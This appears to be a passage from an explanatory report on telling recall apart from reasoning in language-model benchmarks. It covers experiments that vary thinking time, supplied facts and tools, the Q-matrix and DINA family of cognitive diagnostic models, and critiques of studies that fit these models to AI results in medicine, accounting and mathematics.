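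They assumed that the model could access the same knowledge at both settings, so any improvement had to come from reasoning. WikiProfile's results cast doubt on that assumption. In a sample of the questions they checked, human reviewers attributed 90% of the wrong answers to insufficient reasoning rather than lack of knowledge, and a language model acting as judge attributed 91%. This evidence is useful, but it is unclear which category covers errors where the model had stored a fact but failed to recall it.

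Some questions will also pass this filter by luck. A model that guesses among four options, once at each setting, will be wrong and then right 19% of the time (0.75 × 0.25). But luck can't explain the whole set, because GPT-5 played no part in choosing the questions, and the gap between its high- and low-effort scores still widened from 3.0 points on SciReas to 12.2 on SciReas-Pro. SciReas-Pro is therefore a good collection of questions on which thinking helps, but it is unclear how many of them need reasoning and how many need a fact that is hard to recall.

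### Supplying the facts separately

If poor recall may be hiding how well a model reasons, an examiner can put the facts in the prompt. Li and colleagues do this with a method called KRUX. A strong model, DeepSeek-R1, attempts a question and writes a reasoning trace. A second pass extracts general statements from the trace, such as definitions, mechanisms and relationships, and leaves out anything specific to the question. The model under test then gets these "knowledge ingredients" along with the question.

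They tested small Qwen and Llama models before and after training on reasoning traces in mathematics, science or both. The table shows accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B. As a baseline, each version received the facts from its own trace instead of R1's.

| Version of Llama | GPQA, own facts | GPQA, R1's facts | MMLU-Pro, own facts | MMLU-Pro, R1's facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.1% | 43.6% | 47.7% | 60.5% |
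| Trained on mathematics and science traces | 39.4% | 54.7% | 63.8% | 72.7% |

On GPQA, R1's facts helped the original Llama and Qwen models more than the extra training did. On MMLU-Pro, the training helped Llama slightly more. Even after training in reasoning, the model still benefited from the facts.

Most of the training's benefit also remained when both versions had the same facts. On GPQA the benefit was 10 points with the models' own facts and 11 with R1's, and on MMLU-Pro it fell from 16 to 12. If the training had only improved recall, R1's facts should have removed much more of the benefit. Some of the benefit probably came from using facts better, though the drop on MMLU-Pro means better recall may also have contributed.

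Li and colleagues also took the facts that appeared in the traces of the mathematics-trained models and quizzed the original models on them. On the quiz questions based on GPQA, the original Qwen scored 72.3% and its mathematics-trained version scored 73.0%, so the training had added little knowledge of these facts. But the original Qwen scored 63.7% on MMLU-Pro when given the trained version's facts, compared with 59.0% when given its own. Apparently, it could recall most of these facts when asked about them but didn't produce them while solving the problem.

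This failure differs from the one in WikiProfile, where a model that can't name the band from the club has trouble retrieving the requested answer. A model that answers (a) correctly but never uses the half-life in (c) has failed to identify the fact as relevant. Deciding what is relevant is arguably part of reasoning.

### How supplied facts can give away the solution

A list of relevant facts is also a hint about how to solve the problem. In the medical case where the examinee has to name the patient's failing gland, an examiner might supply the general fact that a lack of aldosterone lowers sodium and raises potassium. This fact mentions neither the patient nor the gland, but from it the examinee can tell to focus on the patient's sodium and potassium and look for the gland that makes aldosterone. Even an examinee who already knew the fact could benefit from being reminded of it.

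Supplying the half-life in (c) gives away much less, because the question already makes clear that one is needed. The problem grows with the number of facts that might be relevant. On a hard chemistry question, choosing the right three principles may be most of the work, and R1's trace already contains that choice.

To check whether the supplied facts gave away answers, Li and colleagues manually reviewed the statements from 300 traces and found none that leaked part of an answer or referred to details of the question. They also gave each model the facts from its own traces, which made no significant difference. For example, Qwen scored 35.3% on GPQA with no added facts and 34.2% with its own. This suggests that the extraction step wasn't adding answers. It is a weaker check on hints, since a model gains little from a hint towards an approach it has already tried. R1's facts can still point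 a weaker model towards an approach it hadn't considered.

They recognise that supplied facts may narrow the search for a solution even when the model already knew them. To reduce this hint, they also explore mixing in facts from other questions in the same subject, so that the model still has to choose which to use. The added facts need to be plausible, because a list with one fact about sodium and nine about bones would give away almost as much as the relevant facts alone.

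Errors that remain after the facts are supplied don't all come from poor reasoning either. The facts come from R1's own attempts, which can be wrong or leave out something important. The trained Llama missed 45% of GPQA questions even with R1's facts, and some of those errors may still have come from a lack of knowledge.

It would help to vary thinking time and supplied facts together. If more thinking time still improves a model's answer to (c) when the half-life is in the prompt, better recall of the half-life can't be the reason. This works best when the examiner knows which facts a question needs, as with carbon-14, and less well when another model has to guess them.

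### What search and code add

Comparing scores with and without tools has the most direct practical use, since many people use models that can search the web, but it is also the hardest contrast to interpret. DeepSeek reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 scored 42.7% on HLE without tools and 60.0% with them, figures that LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* recorded in October 2026. The model card doesn't detail which tools the model had.

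The 17.3-point gain may not show how often missing facts held the model back, because "tools" often includes a program that runs code as well as a search engine. A search engine could supply a half-life or a rule of Hebrew pronunciation, but code could help by checking thousands of cases, which has nothing to do with recall. The gain would be a rough measure of missing facts if the only tool had been a search engine restricted to reference works.

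In Anthropic's spring 2026 tests, Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them on the exam from Phan and colleagues. The tools included web search, page retrieval and code execution. The model could also condense its earlier work every 50,000 tokens and continue up to a total of 3 million, so some of the 7.9-point gain may have come from working for longer.

Search can also turn up the exam's own answers. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* warns that search engines have indexed copies of HLE, along with blogs and papers that discuss it. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam and had Claude Opus 4.6 review every transcript. If the tested model had clearly found an answer on such a site, Anthropic marked that answer wrong.

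An improved version of this check found three more cases in the results for Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic (2026) lowered that model's score from 53.1% to 53.0%. The small change is reassuring, but the check can only catch lookups that leave signs in the transcript.

Forbidding tools doesn't remove the effect of contamination in training. BrowseComp asks for information that is hard to find on the web, so a model without web access should rarely answer correctly. *Section 6*, a set of notes on Claude Mythos Preview's capabilities, reports that the model scored 24.0% with neither tools nor thinking, and describes this as a sign of limited contamination. Some of the answers could also be ordinary stored facts. If memorised answers raise the score without tools, the gap between scores with and without tools will understate how much tools can help on new questions.

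A more informative test would run each model with no tools, with search only, with code only, and with both, keeping the same limit on total output each time. A gain from code alone would suggest that the questions require calculation, while a gain from search alone would suggest that the model found either missing facts or leaked answers. The examiner would need to read the search logs to tell which it found.

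The table sets out what the three contrasts can and can't separate.

| Contrast | What stays the same | What remains mixed in the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off or on | The question, the facts in the prompt, the model's stored knowledge and its tools | Better recall, better inference, more reliable calculation and lucky changes of answer |
| Facts left out or supplied | The question, the model, its thinking setting and its tools | Knowledge the model lacked, knowledge it had but didn't recall, and hints about how to solve the problem |
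| Tools forbidden or allowed | The question and the model's stored knowledge | Legitimate lookup, calculation by code, leaked answers and sometimes more time to work |

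## How do cognitive diagnostic models turn right and wrong answers into a skill profile?

One approach is to give an examinee more time, facts or tools and see how its answer to a question changes. Another is to keep the conditions the same and compare its answers to different questions. If a chemistry student can state half-lives but fails every decay calculation, the failures probably don't come from not knowing the half-lives. Cognitive diagnostic models turn this kind of inference into a calculation. Researchers developed them mainly for people, and *A Survey of Models for Cognitive Diagnosis* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) traces them to a complaint that earlier test theory measured only a person's overall ability.

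### Attributes, the Q-matrix and mastery profiles

The analyst starts by listing the attributes, which are the skills or pieces of knowledge that the test requires. In the simplest models, an examinee either has an attribute or lacks it. Decay problems might have two: recall (knowing the half-lives of common isotopes) and reasoning (working out how much of a sample remains). The Q-matrix, which Tatsuoka proposed in 1983, has a row for each question and a column for each attribute. A 1 means that the question requires the attribute. The three carbon-14 questions would look like this:

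| Question | Recall | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| (a) What is the half-life? | 1 | 0 |
| (b) How much remains, with the half-life supplied? | 0 | 1 |
| (c) How much remains, without the half-life? | 1 | 1 |

A mastery profile lists which attributes an examinee has. Two attributes, recall and reasoning, allow four profiles: neither, recall only, reasoning only, and both. K attributes allow 2^K profiles, so eight attributes allow 256.

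A Q-matrix is more informative than a single Bloom level because it can mark (c) as requiring both skills. But the skills it lists for an item are the same for every examinee, so if a language model answers (b) from memory, the analysis will still count that as evidence of reasoning.

### DINA and its relatives

The best-known diagnostic model is DINA, short for "deterministic input, noisy 'and' gate". The "and" means that an examinee needs all the required attributes together. DINA first defines an ideal response, ξ, for each examinee and question:

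ξ = 1 if the examinee has every attribute the question requires, and 0 otherwise.

It then allows for errors and luck:

P(correct) = 1 − s if ξ = 1, and g if ξ = 0.

Here s is the slip rate and g is the guess rate, and each question can have its own values for both. The names are a little misleading, because a wrong answer key would produce "slips" by examinees who had solved the problem, and a correct answer found by eliminating options would count as a "guess".

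DINA assumes that having only one of the two skills needed for (c) is no better than having neither. DINO replaces "and" with "or", so any one of the required attributes is enough. It could suit a leaked question that a language model can answer either by remembering the answer or by working it out. G-DINA is more general and lets each combination of attributes have its own chance of success. For a question that requires two attributes,

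P(correct) = δ₀ + δ₁α₁ + δ₂α₂ + δ₁₂α₁α₂,

where each α is 1 if the examinee has that attribute and 0 if not. Setting δ₁ and δ₂ to zero gives DINA, with δ₀ equal to the guess rate. G-DINA could therefore represent an examinee who doesn't know the half-life but estimates it and picks the nearest option. The price of this flexibility is that there are more numbers to estimate.

### A worked example

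Suppose a test has four questions. Two ask for the half-lives of carbon-14 and iodine-131, so their rows are (1,0). The other two ask how much of a cobalt-60 or strontium-90 sample remains after a certain time, without giving the half-life, so their rows are (1,1). Each question uses a different isotope because DINA assumes that an examinee's answers are independent given the examinee's skill profile. If two questions relied on the half-life of carbon-14, an examinee who misremembered it could get both wrong.

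In this example, every question has a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.2, and the four profiles are equally likely before the test. An examinee gets both recall questions right and both calculations wrong.

| Profile | Chance of right, right, wrong, wrong | Probability after the test |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0256 | 0.04 |
| Recall only | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.5184 | 0.90 |
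| Reasoning only | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0256 | 0.04 |
| Both | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0081 | 0.01 |

Because the profiles started out equally likely, the last column is each chance divided by their total, 0.5777. "Recall only" is the clear favourite.

An examinee who failed both recall questions but got both calculations right would have the same total score. DINA would assign "recall only" a probability of less than 1% and assign the highest probabilities to the two profiles without recall, counting the correct calculations as lucky guesses. In a language model, this odd pattern might also be a sign that the calculation questions had leaked.

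### A tie that more questions can't break

Now suppose the examinee gets all four questions wrong. The chance of this is 0.8⁴ = 0.4096 both for someone with neither skill and for someone with reasoning only, 0.0064 for someone with recall only, and 0.0001 for someone with both skills. After the test, "neither" and "reasoning only" each have a probability of about 0.50.

The examinee almost certainly lacks recall, but the answers cannot distinguish "reasoning only" from "neither". Every question requires recall, so someone without it has an ideal response of 0 to every question, whether or not they can reason. Asking a thousand more questions of the same two kinds would not help. If the analyst had assumed that "reasoning only" was three times as common as "neither", the result would have been about 0.75 to 0.25 instead. *Non-identifiability, equivalence classes, and attribute-specific classification*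 (Zhang, DeCarlo and Ying, 2013) discusses a test with just these two rows and says that any decision between the two profiles would "solely be a reflection of the prior information".

One question like (b), which supplies the half-life, breaks the tie between "reasoning only" and "neither". A correct answer raises the probability of "reasoning only" to about 0.82 and lowers that of "neither" to 0.18. A second correct answer to this kind of question would raise "reasoning only" to 0.95. A wrong answer to the first question would instead raise "neither" to 0.88.

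The problem also occurs in a well-known set of real answers to fraction problems, where DINA often estimates that people who got everything wrong have most of the skills. Zhang, DeCarlo and Ying simulated 5,000 examinees taking a six-question test of three skills, with no question isolating the second or third. When they fitted DINA ten times from different starting values, the estimated chance that an examinee with no correct answers had the third skill ranged from 0.04 to 0.89.

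They recommend leaving an attribute unclassified when the answers don't provide enough evidence to classify it. In the simulation, ordinary DINA misclassified between 19% and 44% of examinees on the third skill, depending on the run. Their rule reduced this to 4%, but left 56% of examinees unclassified. For the examinee with four wrong answers about isotopes, the rule would classify recall as missing and leave reasoning blank, because the test can't support a conclusion about reasoning.

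### Every skill needs a question of its own

A Q-matrix is complete if it can distinguish every possible profile. Under DINA, this requires each attribute to have at least one question that needs only that attribute. *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability* (Gu and Xu, 2017) credits the concept to *Cluster Analysis for Cognitive Diagnosis* (Chiu, Douglas and Li, 2009). The underlying problem was known by the early 1990s.

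Completeness is enough if the analyst already knows the slip and guess rates. Usually, though, these have to be estimated from the same answers, along with the share of examinees who have each profile. Gu and Xu proved that two more conditions are then necessary:

- Each attribute must appear in at least three questions.
- After setting aside one isolating question per attribute, no two columns of the remaining table may be identical.

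A test with one question like (a), one like (b) and eight like (c) looks natural but fails the second condition. Gu and Xu simulated 100,000 examinees taking such a test and found two sets of estimates that fitted the answers equally well. The guess rates for the two isolating questions were 0.20 and 0.20 in one set, and 0.32 and 0.05 in the other. Testing more people would not have helped, but replacing one of the eight combined questions with a second one like (a) would. The five-question test above, with its two recall questions, two combined questions and one that supplies the half-life, also meets all the conditions.

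The need for isolating questions assumes that every profile can occur. If nobody could reason without recall, the "reasoning only" profile would be impossible and the tie would disappear. School subjects sometimes justify assuming that one skill depends on another. *Developing a Learning Progression for Probability Based on the GDINA Model* describes a 26-question test of nine skills in which every question requires the first skill, which can work if the other eight build on it. But even with a known order of skills, Cai, Tu and Ding (2018) found in a simulation in *Theorems and Methods of a Complete Q Matrix With Attribute Hierarchies* that leaving out just one needed type of question sharply reduced accuracy for the related skill. For language models, assuming that reasoning depends on recall would rule out the case of most interest, a model that calculates well but doesn't know the half-life.

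Whether an expert benchmark's Q-matrix is complete depends on how finely the analyst divides the skills. Humanity's Last Exam includes a question about a hummingbird's tail that is nearly pure recall, and one about a sphere in a package that is nearly pure reasoning. If recall and reasoning are the only attributes, its Q-matrix might be complete. But recall is hardly a single skill, since a model may recall the rules of Hebrew pronunciation and nothing about hummingbird anatomy. Dividing recall by subject produces many attributes, and a complete Q-matrix then needs a question that tests each one alone.

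Questions that require only one skill are hard to write in expert fields. To isolate reasoning in organic chemistry, the writer has to supply every relevant fact, and even then the examinee must understand the terms. Question selection can also make completeness harder to achieve. Single-skill questions are often easier than those that combine several skills, so a filter that keeps only the questions current models fail tends to remove the single-skill ones.

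### Building and checking a Q-matrix

The usual way to build the matrix of questions and skills is to ask experts. *Applying GenAI to Optimize Q-Matrix Construction for Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment* (Du, Shen and Ma, 2026) used a matrix that seven experts had made for a 20-question English reading test with eight attributes. The experts trained together and then rated the questions separately, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.569. For one question, four experts marked inferring a cause, four marked understanding a sentence's literal meaning, and two other skills got one vote each. After discussion, all seven agreed on the first two skills for that question, and kappa for the whole test rose to 0.833. The kappa from before the discussion is the better guide to what a different panel might produce.

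Examinees can also supply evidence for a Q-matrix. Sixteen students wrote down their thoughts and strategies while taking the same test, and two researchers turned these reports into a separate Q-matrix. This method has the advantage of using what students did, but it shares the weaknesses of other self-reports.

Mistakes in the matrix distort the other estimates in predictable ways. If an analyst forgets that (c) requires recall, DINA will record slips when students who can calculate but don't know the half-life get it wrong. If the analyst wrongly adds recall to (b), DINA will record guesses when the same students get it right. An unexpectedly high slip or guess rate is a reason to look at the question again.

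Statistical checks use the answers more systematically. For example, if people with and without recall do equally well on (b), a check would flag (b)'s recall entry for a change from 1 to 0. These checks are partly circular, because the analyst usually relies on the provisional matrix to estimate who has recall. They can also flag changes that make no sense to a subject expert.

*Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* (2018) proves that, under DINA, the answers can in principle determine the whole matrix if the true matrix is complete and meets further conditions. The result assumes that DINA is the right model, and a finite sample may not be enough to recover the matrix. Even a perfectly recovered matrix would have unlabelled columns, so a person would still have to decide which column, if any, represents reasoning.

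### How many examinees are enough?

The number of examinees needed depends partly on how many parameters the model has. For a test of K attributes, DINA estimates a slip rate and a guess rate for each question, plus 2^K − 1 independent profile shares. The five-question isotope test therefore has 13 parameters. A test of eight attributes has 255 profile shares in addition to its slip and guess rates. G-DINA has more parameters than DINA for every question that requires more than one attribute.

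There is no universal minimum sample size, but a simple calculation shows how much the number of examinees affects precision. Suppose a question's true guess rate is 0.2 and the analyst knows which examinees lack the required skills. The 95% interval for the estimated guess rate would run from about 0.12 to 0.28 with 100 examinees who lack the skills, and from 0 to about 0.45 with ten. In practice, the analyst has to infer who lacks the skills, so the uncertainty is larger.

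Adding questions gives more evidence about each examinee's profile, but it also adds slip and guess rates that take more examinees to estimate precisely. AI benchmarks are poorly suited to these methods because they tend to have thousands of questions and perhaps a few dozen models, whereas school tests often have thousands of pupils and a few dozen questions.

### Designing a test or reusing one

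Many researchers fit diagnostic models to existing tests, a practice called retrofitting. It is cheap, and it can show whether a purpose-built test would be worth the expense. But most large tests aim for one reliable overall score, so their makers favour questions that the same pupils tend to get right. They may drop a question that different pupils get right, even though it could separate two skills. The analyst also has to infer the Q-matrix after the test is written, and can't add questions that isolate a skill.

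*Optimizing Large-Scale Mathematical Assessments* (Effatpanah, Kunina-Habenicht and colleagues, 2026) analyses 5,336 third-grade pupils' answers to a test that started from a list of skills instead. The test was part of Luxembourg's national school monitoring. Its developers identified eight attributes, including simple addition, multiplication and division, units of measurement, and applying mathematics to real situations. They used software to generate questions with specified attributes, so each question's entries in the Q-matrix were set when it was generated. A statistical check suggested several changes to the matrix, but the researchers rejected most as implausible and accepted only a few additions.

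The comparison covered several diagnostic models. The additive model in the table is a version of G-DINA in which each skill raises the chance of success separately.

| Model | Numbers to estimate | Misfit (−2 × log-likelihood, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DINA | 307 | 276,480 |
| DINO | 307 | 279,478 |
| Additive | 416 | 273,097 |
| G-DINA | 645 | 273,468 |

DINA and DINO fitted worst overall. Pupils with some of the required skills apparently did better than DINA allows, so its "and" rule may be too strict even for primary-school arithmetic. G-DINA fitted worse than the additive model, which is odd because it includes that model as a special case, so its best possible fit can't be worse. The fitting procedure probably failed to find that best fit, despite several starting points and more than 5,000 pupils.

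Effatpanah and colleagues preferred an additive model with an assumed order of skills; that order reduced the number of possible profiles from 256 to 60. They estimated that the model placed 68% of pupils in exactly the right profile, compared with 61% for G-DINA. Accuracy for single skills was higher, between 87% and 99% across the two models, because a profile is right only if all eight of its entries are right. These estimates come from the fitted models themselves, since nobody knows the pupils' true profiles.

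The profiles added detail that total scores hide. Two pupils each scored 43 points, but one had probably mastered multiplication and division and not units of measurement or applying mathematics to real situations, while the other probably had the reverse profile. A teacher could reasonably give them different work. Whether such profiles improve predictions is less clear. Effatpanah and colleagues cite an earlier study of a German diagnostic arithmetic test in which skill scores did not predict mathematics grades significantly better than a single score did.

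The Luxembourg study doesn't directly show that designing a test works better than retrofitting one, because it had no retrofitted test for comparison. The developers had also removed questions that fitted a single-ability model poorly, which is one of the practices that make retrofitting weak, and the researchers still call the test non-diagnostic. The case for designing questions around skills therefore rests mostly on the logic of the method. If no question isolates reasoning, a designer can write one that does, but someone reusing an old test can only report the gap.

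### How well do language models draft Q-matrices?

Expert panels are slow, so researchers have begun asking language models to fill in the table. *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction* (Zhang, Jin and Xue, 2026) tested four models on 11 fraction-subtraction questions covering four skills: basic subtraction, simplifying, separating whole numbers from fractions, and borrowing. In one method, the model filled in the table directly. In the other, it solved each question and labelled its steps with the skills they used, and the researchers built the table from those labels. They repeated each set-up 100 times and used the majority result for each entry.

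| Method | Entries that match the experts | Questions with all four entries matching |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 87.7% | 56.4% |
| From labelled steps | 80.9% | 36.4% |

The figures in the middle column are less impressive than they look, because a program that wrote 1 everywhere would match 72.7% of the entries in the experts' table. The direct drafts do clearly better than that, and the drafts from labelled steps do somewhat better.

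A mismatch isn't always the language model's mistake. The experts assigned skills by type of question, so they could mark a question as requiring simplification even if its numbers left nothing to simplify. The language models often left out simplification for two questions, and two statistical checks on real examinees' answers also supported removing it there. In other cases, a model carried out the right step but labelled it as a different skill.

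The experts' table has been public for decades, so the language models might have remembered it. Zhang, Jin and Xue repeated the direct method on questions with the same structure and new numbers, and the agreement largely persisted. So memory doesn't explain most of the agreement, though it remains a possible explanation for one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, at low randomness settings.

Two tables can fit the data equally well and still give different diagnoses. Under DINA, the table built from DeepSeek V4 Flash's labelled steps fitted the answers of 536 examinees about as well as the experts' table. But when the researchers used G-DINA to assign profiles, only 64% of examinees got the same profile from both tables. The drafts also changed between runs. In a typical set-up, about 25% of entries varied across the 100 direct drafts, and 41% varied across the drafts from labelled steps.

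Agreement with experts was lower on a harder task. *A Framework for Human-AI Q-Matrix Refinement* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used a 26-question thermodynamics test whose attributes are misconceptions, such as thinking that heat is a substance. GPT-5 found 41 of the 76 links that experts had marked between questions and misconceptions, and added 52 others. But after the researchers gave it worked examples from experts, its table predicted students' answers better than the experts' table did, scoring 0.780 against 0.717 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers caution that better prediction doesn't show that a table describes students' thinking correctly.

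Having experts revise a language model's draft table may work best. On the English reading test, Du and colleagues compared the experts' table, the students' table, three drafts by language models, and one of those drafts after experts had revised it. The revised draft had the best absolute fit and the highest classification accuracy, while the unrevised drafts had mixed results. This is only one test. Revising a draft should also take experts less time than writing a table from scratch.

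However, better drafting can't make up for missing questions. Zhang, Jin and Xue checked all 2,000 of their drafts, and none was complete. The experts' table was incomplete too, because every question that required one of the other three skills also required basic subtraction. Isolating simplification would require adding a question such as "Reduce 6/8 to its lowest terms."

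## Have diagnostic models found distinct skills in AI scores?

Since 2025, several research groups have fitted diagnostic models to the answers of language models instead of pupils. What the resulting profiles can show about recall and reasoning depends on the attributes the researchers chose. If a Q-matrix had one column for "radioactive decay", all three carbon-14 questions would get a 1 in it, although (a) requires a remembered half-life, (b) a calculation and (c) both. A language model that knows no half-lives and one that can't calculate could then end up with the same profile. Of the four applications described first, three use only topics of this kind as attributes.

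A profile also needs to provide information that the total score doesn't. If models with higher total scores also do better on every attribute, a profile of 22 or 70 attributes only repeats the total.

### Medicine: two specialties that no model mastered

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained evaluation of large language models in medicine*, gave 41 models 2,809 multiple-choice questions from a Chinese national test bank. Experts had labelled each question with one to three of 22 specialties. The researchers' method compares a model's answers with the ideal answers for each possible mastery profile and picks the closest profile, without estimating slip and guess rates.

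| Specialty | Questions | Models that mastered it |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiology, endocrinology, oncology and 12 others | 21 to 454 each | 41 of 41 |
| Pharmacology | 6 | 40 |
| Neuroscience | 3 | 40 |
| Emergency medicine | 52 | 39 |
| Anaesthetics and intensive care | 21 | 39 |
| Radiology | 3 | 36 |
| ECG, hypertension and lipids | 48 | 0 |
| Liver disorders | 15 | 0 |

Zheng and colleagues interpret the two zeros as serious gaps in knowledge and warn hospitals against using such models in a liver department, but the rest of the table makes that interpretation hard to believe. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a tiny model with one of the lower total scores, is rated as having mastered at least 17 specialties, including cardiology. OpenAI's o1 is rated as not having mastered liver disorders, although it answered 2,548 questions correctly (91%).

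The way the method weights questions could produce this pattern. It multiplies each mismatch between actual and ideal answers by

1 / [p(1 − p)],

where p is the share of models that got the question right. If half of them did, the weight is 4. If all or none did, the formula would divide by zero, so the researchers substitute 0.0001, which gives a weight of about 10,000. These unanimous questions reveal nothing about how the models differ, yet they can outweigh everything else.

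Suppose that all 41 models failed one of the 15 liver questions, perhaps because its answer key is wrong, and that one model got the other 14 right. Suppose also that 90% of models got each of those 14 right. Classifying this model as having mastered liver disorders produces one mismatch, with a weight of 10,000. Classifying it as not having mastered them produces 14 mismatches with a weight of about 11 each, or 156 in total. Because 156 is the smaller total, the method will choose "not mastered" for a model that scored 14 out of 15. The opposite can happen in a large specialty with many easy questions, where the questions that every model got right would lead the method to classify even the weakest model as having mastered the specialty.

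The zeros are therefore probably an artefact. The raw percentage of liver questions that each model got right would settle this. Forty-one models also provide very little data for so many attributes, since 22 specialties allow about 4.2 million profiles.

The profiles give almost no information beyond the total score. Thirty-five of the 41 models have the same profile, with every specialty mastered except the two that no model mastered. MedGemma-27B, with 1,890 correct answers, gets the same profile as o1. Zheng and colleagues compare three models that scored between 1,890 and 1,914 to show that models with similar totals can have different strengths, but the number of specialties mastered differs by only one. Only five specialties vary between models, and three of those have six questions or fewer.

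The paper acknowledges that all 22 attributes are subject areas and suggests adding clinical reasoning and differential diagnosis in future. Without such attributes, the study can't separate recall from reasoning, even if the weighting is corrected.

### Finance: 70 concepts with three questions each

In *From Scores to Skills*, Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a test from the syllabus of China's exam for certified public accountants. It covers 70 concepts, such as leases, debt restructuring and long-term investment decisions, with three questions on each. Thirty models answered every question ten times. Each answer was limited to 64 tokens, which leaves little room for written working and so favours answers a model can produce at once.

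The diagnostic method looks for a smaller set of hidden skills that accounts for both the models' answers and the experts' labels. A model counts as having mastered a concept if its estimated probability of mastery is above 0.9.

| Model | Accuracy | Concepts mastered |
|---|---|---|
| GLM4 | 63% | 40 |
| Claude 3.7 | 77% | 39 |
| Doubao 256k | 84% | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 33 |
| ChatGLM3 | 34% | 17 |
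| Llama 3.1 | 57% | 11 |

These profiles clearly differ from the total scores, but the differences may not be real. GLM4's 63% is about 132 correct answers out of 210. If each question tests one concept and GLM4 got all three questions right on each of its 40 mastered concepts, those account for 120, so it got only about 12 of the other 90 right. On the same assumptions, Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 77 of its remaining 111 right. GLM4's knowledge of accounting could be that sharply divided, but it would be surprising.

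Three questions are also too few to compare two models on a concept. If two models had no special strengths and each answered a random 84% of the questions correctly, then on about 34 of the 70 concepts, one would get all three questions right and the other would not. Kuang and colleagues report that Gemini is stronger on leases and Doubao on investment decisions. These differences may be real, but they would need to be confirmed with new questions on the same concepts.

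They support their choice of method by noting that it correctly reproduced 94% of the answers, with an AUC of 0.987. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random guessing would score 0.5. However, they had fitted the method to these same answers, and a flexible method can reproduce both noise and skill.

A case study has a similar limitation. The method classed Claude 3.5 as lacking two concepts, and the researchers confirmed that it had got all six questions on them wrong. Counting the wrong answers would have revealed the same gap.

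### Mathematics: 28 topics and a very high slip rate

*Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and Gu, 2026) covers far more examinees. Its data are results on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, taken from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. Dropping all models and questions with less than 5% correct left 2,765 models and 903 questions.

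To build the Q-matrix, Liu and colleagues grouped questions whose text and solutions were similar, and named the 28 groups with a language model's help. All are mathematical topics, such as "Triangle Inequality" and "Vector Operations". They then fitted DINA and used the models' answers to revise the matrix. Some revisions make sense. For example, a question about the shortest distance from a point to a curve gained the label "Solve Equations", which its solution requires. But a question about adding up the odd numbers between 500 and 700 gained "Game Theory with Integers", a change they call noise.

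In the fitted results, a model with all the skills a question requires gets it right only 53% of the time on average, while a model without them succeeds 15% of the time. DINA counts the 47% failure rate as "slips", which are supposed to be occasional accidents. The slip rate was much higher on questions that few models got right (a correlation of −0.88 with the share correct). Apparently, the 28 topics miss much of what makes a question hard, and DINA counts the resulting failures as slips. A difficult question about parabolas may need an unusual idea or a long chain of steps, and a Q-matrix of topics has no column for either.

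Average mastery across the 28 topics has a rank correlation of 0.96 with plain accuracy, which Liu and colleagues take as support for the validity of their estimates. The agreement is reassuring, but it also means that average mastery ranks models almost exactly as accuracy does. Any new information has to come from differences between topics, such as the DeepSeek family's mastery of 0.58 for common divisors and 0.20 for vector operations.

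### Why did Llama 2 outrank Llama 3?

In the mathematics study, models based on Meta's Llama 2 averaged 28.5% accuracy, while those based on its successors Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.2 averaged between 11.9% and 15.7%, which suggests a problem with the data. The diagnostic profiles ranked the model families in the same order.

Faulty marking probably explains part of it. The leaderboard's original program looked for a fixed closing sentence and often gave no marks to answers worded differently. In July 2024 a forum user, invalid-access, noted in *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score* that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had scored only 2.72 on these questions. The leaderboard later showed a corrected score of 31%, but another user, MaziyarPanahi, found in *Llama-3.1 70B Math Hard doesn't match its dataset* that the question-by-question files still gave a much lower figure. Leaderboard staff confirmed that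 they had forgotten to update those files. A diagnostic study needs question-level results, so Liu and colleagues may have used the uncorrected files.

Marking problems remained after that correction. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) re-marked the answers of all 3,751 models with a better program, and scores rose by 4.66 points on average. Scores more than doubled for Qwen models and almost tripled for DeepSeek models, which usually put their answers in a box that the old program couldn't read.

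Marks lost by Llama 3 can't explain why Llama 2 scored as high as 28.5%, but the 5% cut-off may. Suppose 95 of 100 Llama 2 models score 2% and the other five, after heavy retraining in mathematics, score 28.5%. The true mean is about 3.3%, but the cut-off removes all but the five strong models and raises the mean to 28.5%. If Llama 3 models pass the cut-off more easily, many mediocre ones would remain and their mean would be lower. Both problems probably contributed, and checking would require the corrected marks and a list of the Llama 2 models that passed the cut-off.

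Marking errors can also distort the profiles. The new program raised scores by 8.27 points in algebra and 6.93 in prealgebra, more than in any other subject, partly because the old program mishandled answers written as sets or matrices. If a marking program rejects correct matrices, a diagnostic model can wrongly show a weakness in vectors. DeepSeek's 0.20 for vector operations might therefore reflect how its models write answers more than their mathematical ability.

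### Adding kinds of thinking to the profile

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, come closest to the distinction between recall and reasoning. They describe mathematics with 35 abilities. Most are topics, but six are cognitive:

- recognising and extracting information
- understanding and manipulating concepts
- analysis, synthesis and verification
- critical reasoning and debugging
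- creative generation
- multi-step problem solving

A language model labelled the questions, and experts checked a random 10% of the labels. Recall is counted as part of the topic abilities rather than as a separate skill, so a low score in geometry could mean either a failure to recall theorems or a failure to use them.

The researchers estimated the abilities of 41 models from three sets of mathematics questions. To test validity, they correlated each estimated ability with accuracy on the questions that require it. For 18 of the 35 abilities, the correlation was above 0.7 on at least two sets. This check is partly circular because the estimates come from answers to those same questions. It shows that the method kept each ability linked to its questions, but the correlations would probably be high even if all 35 were a single ability.

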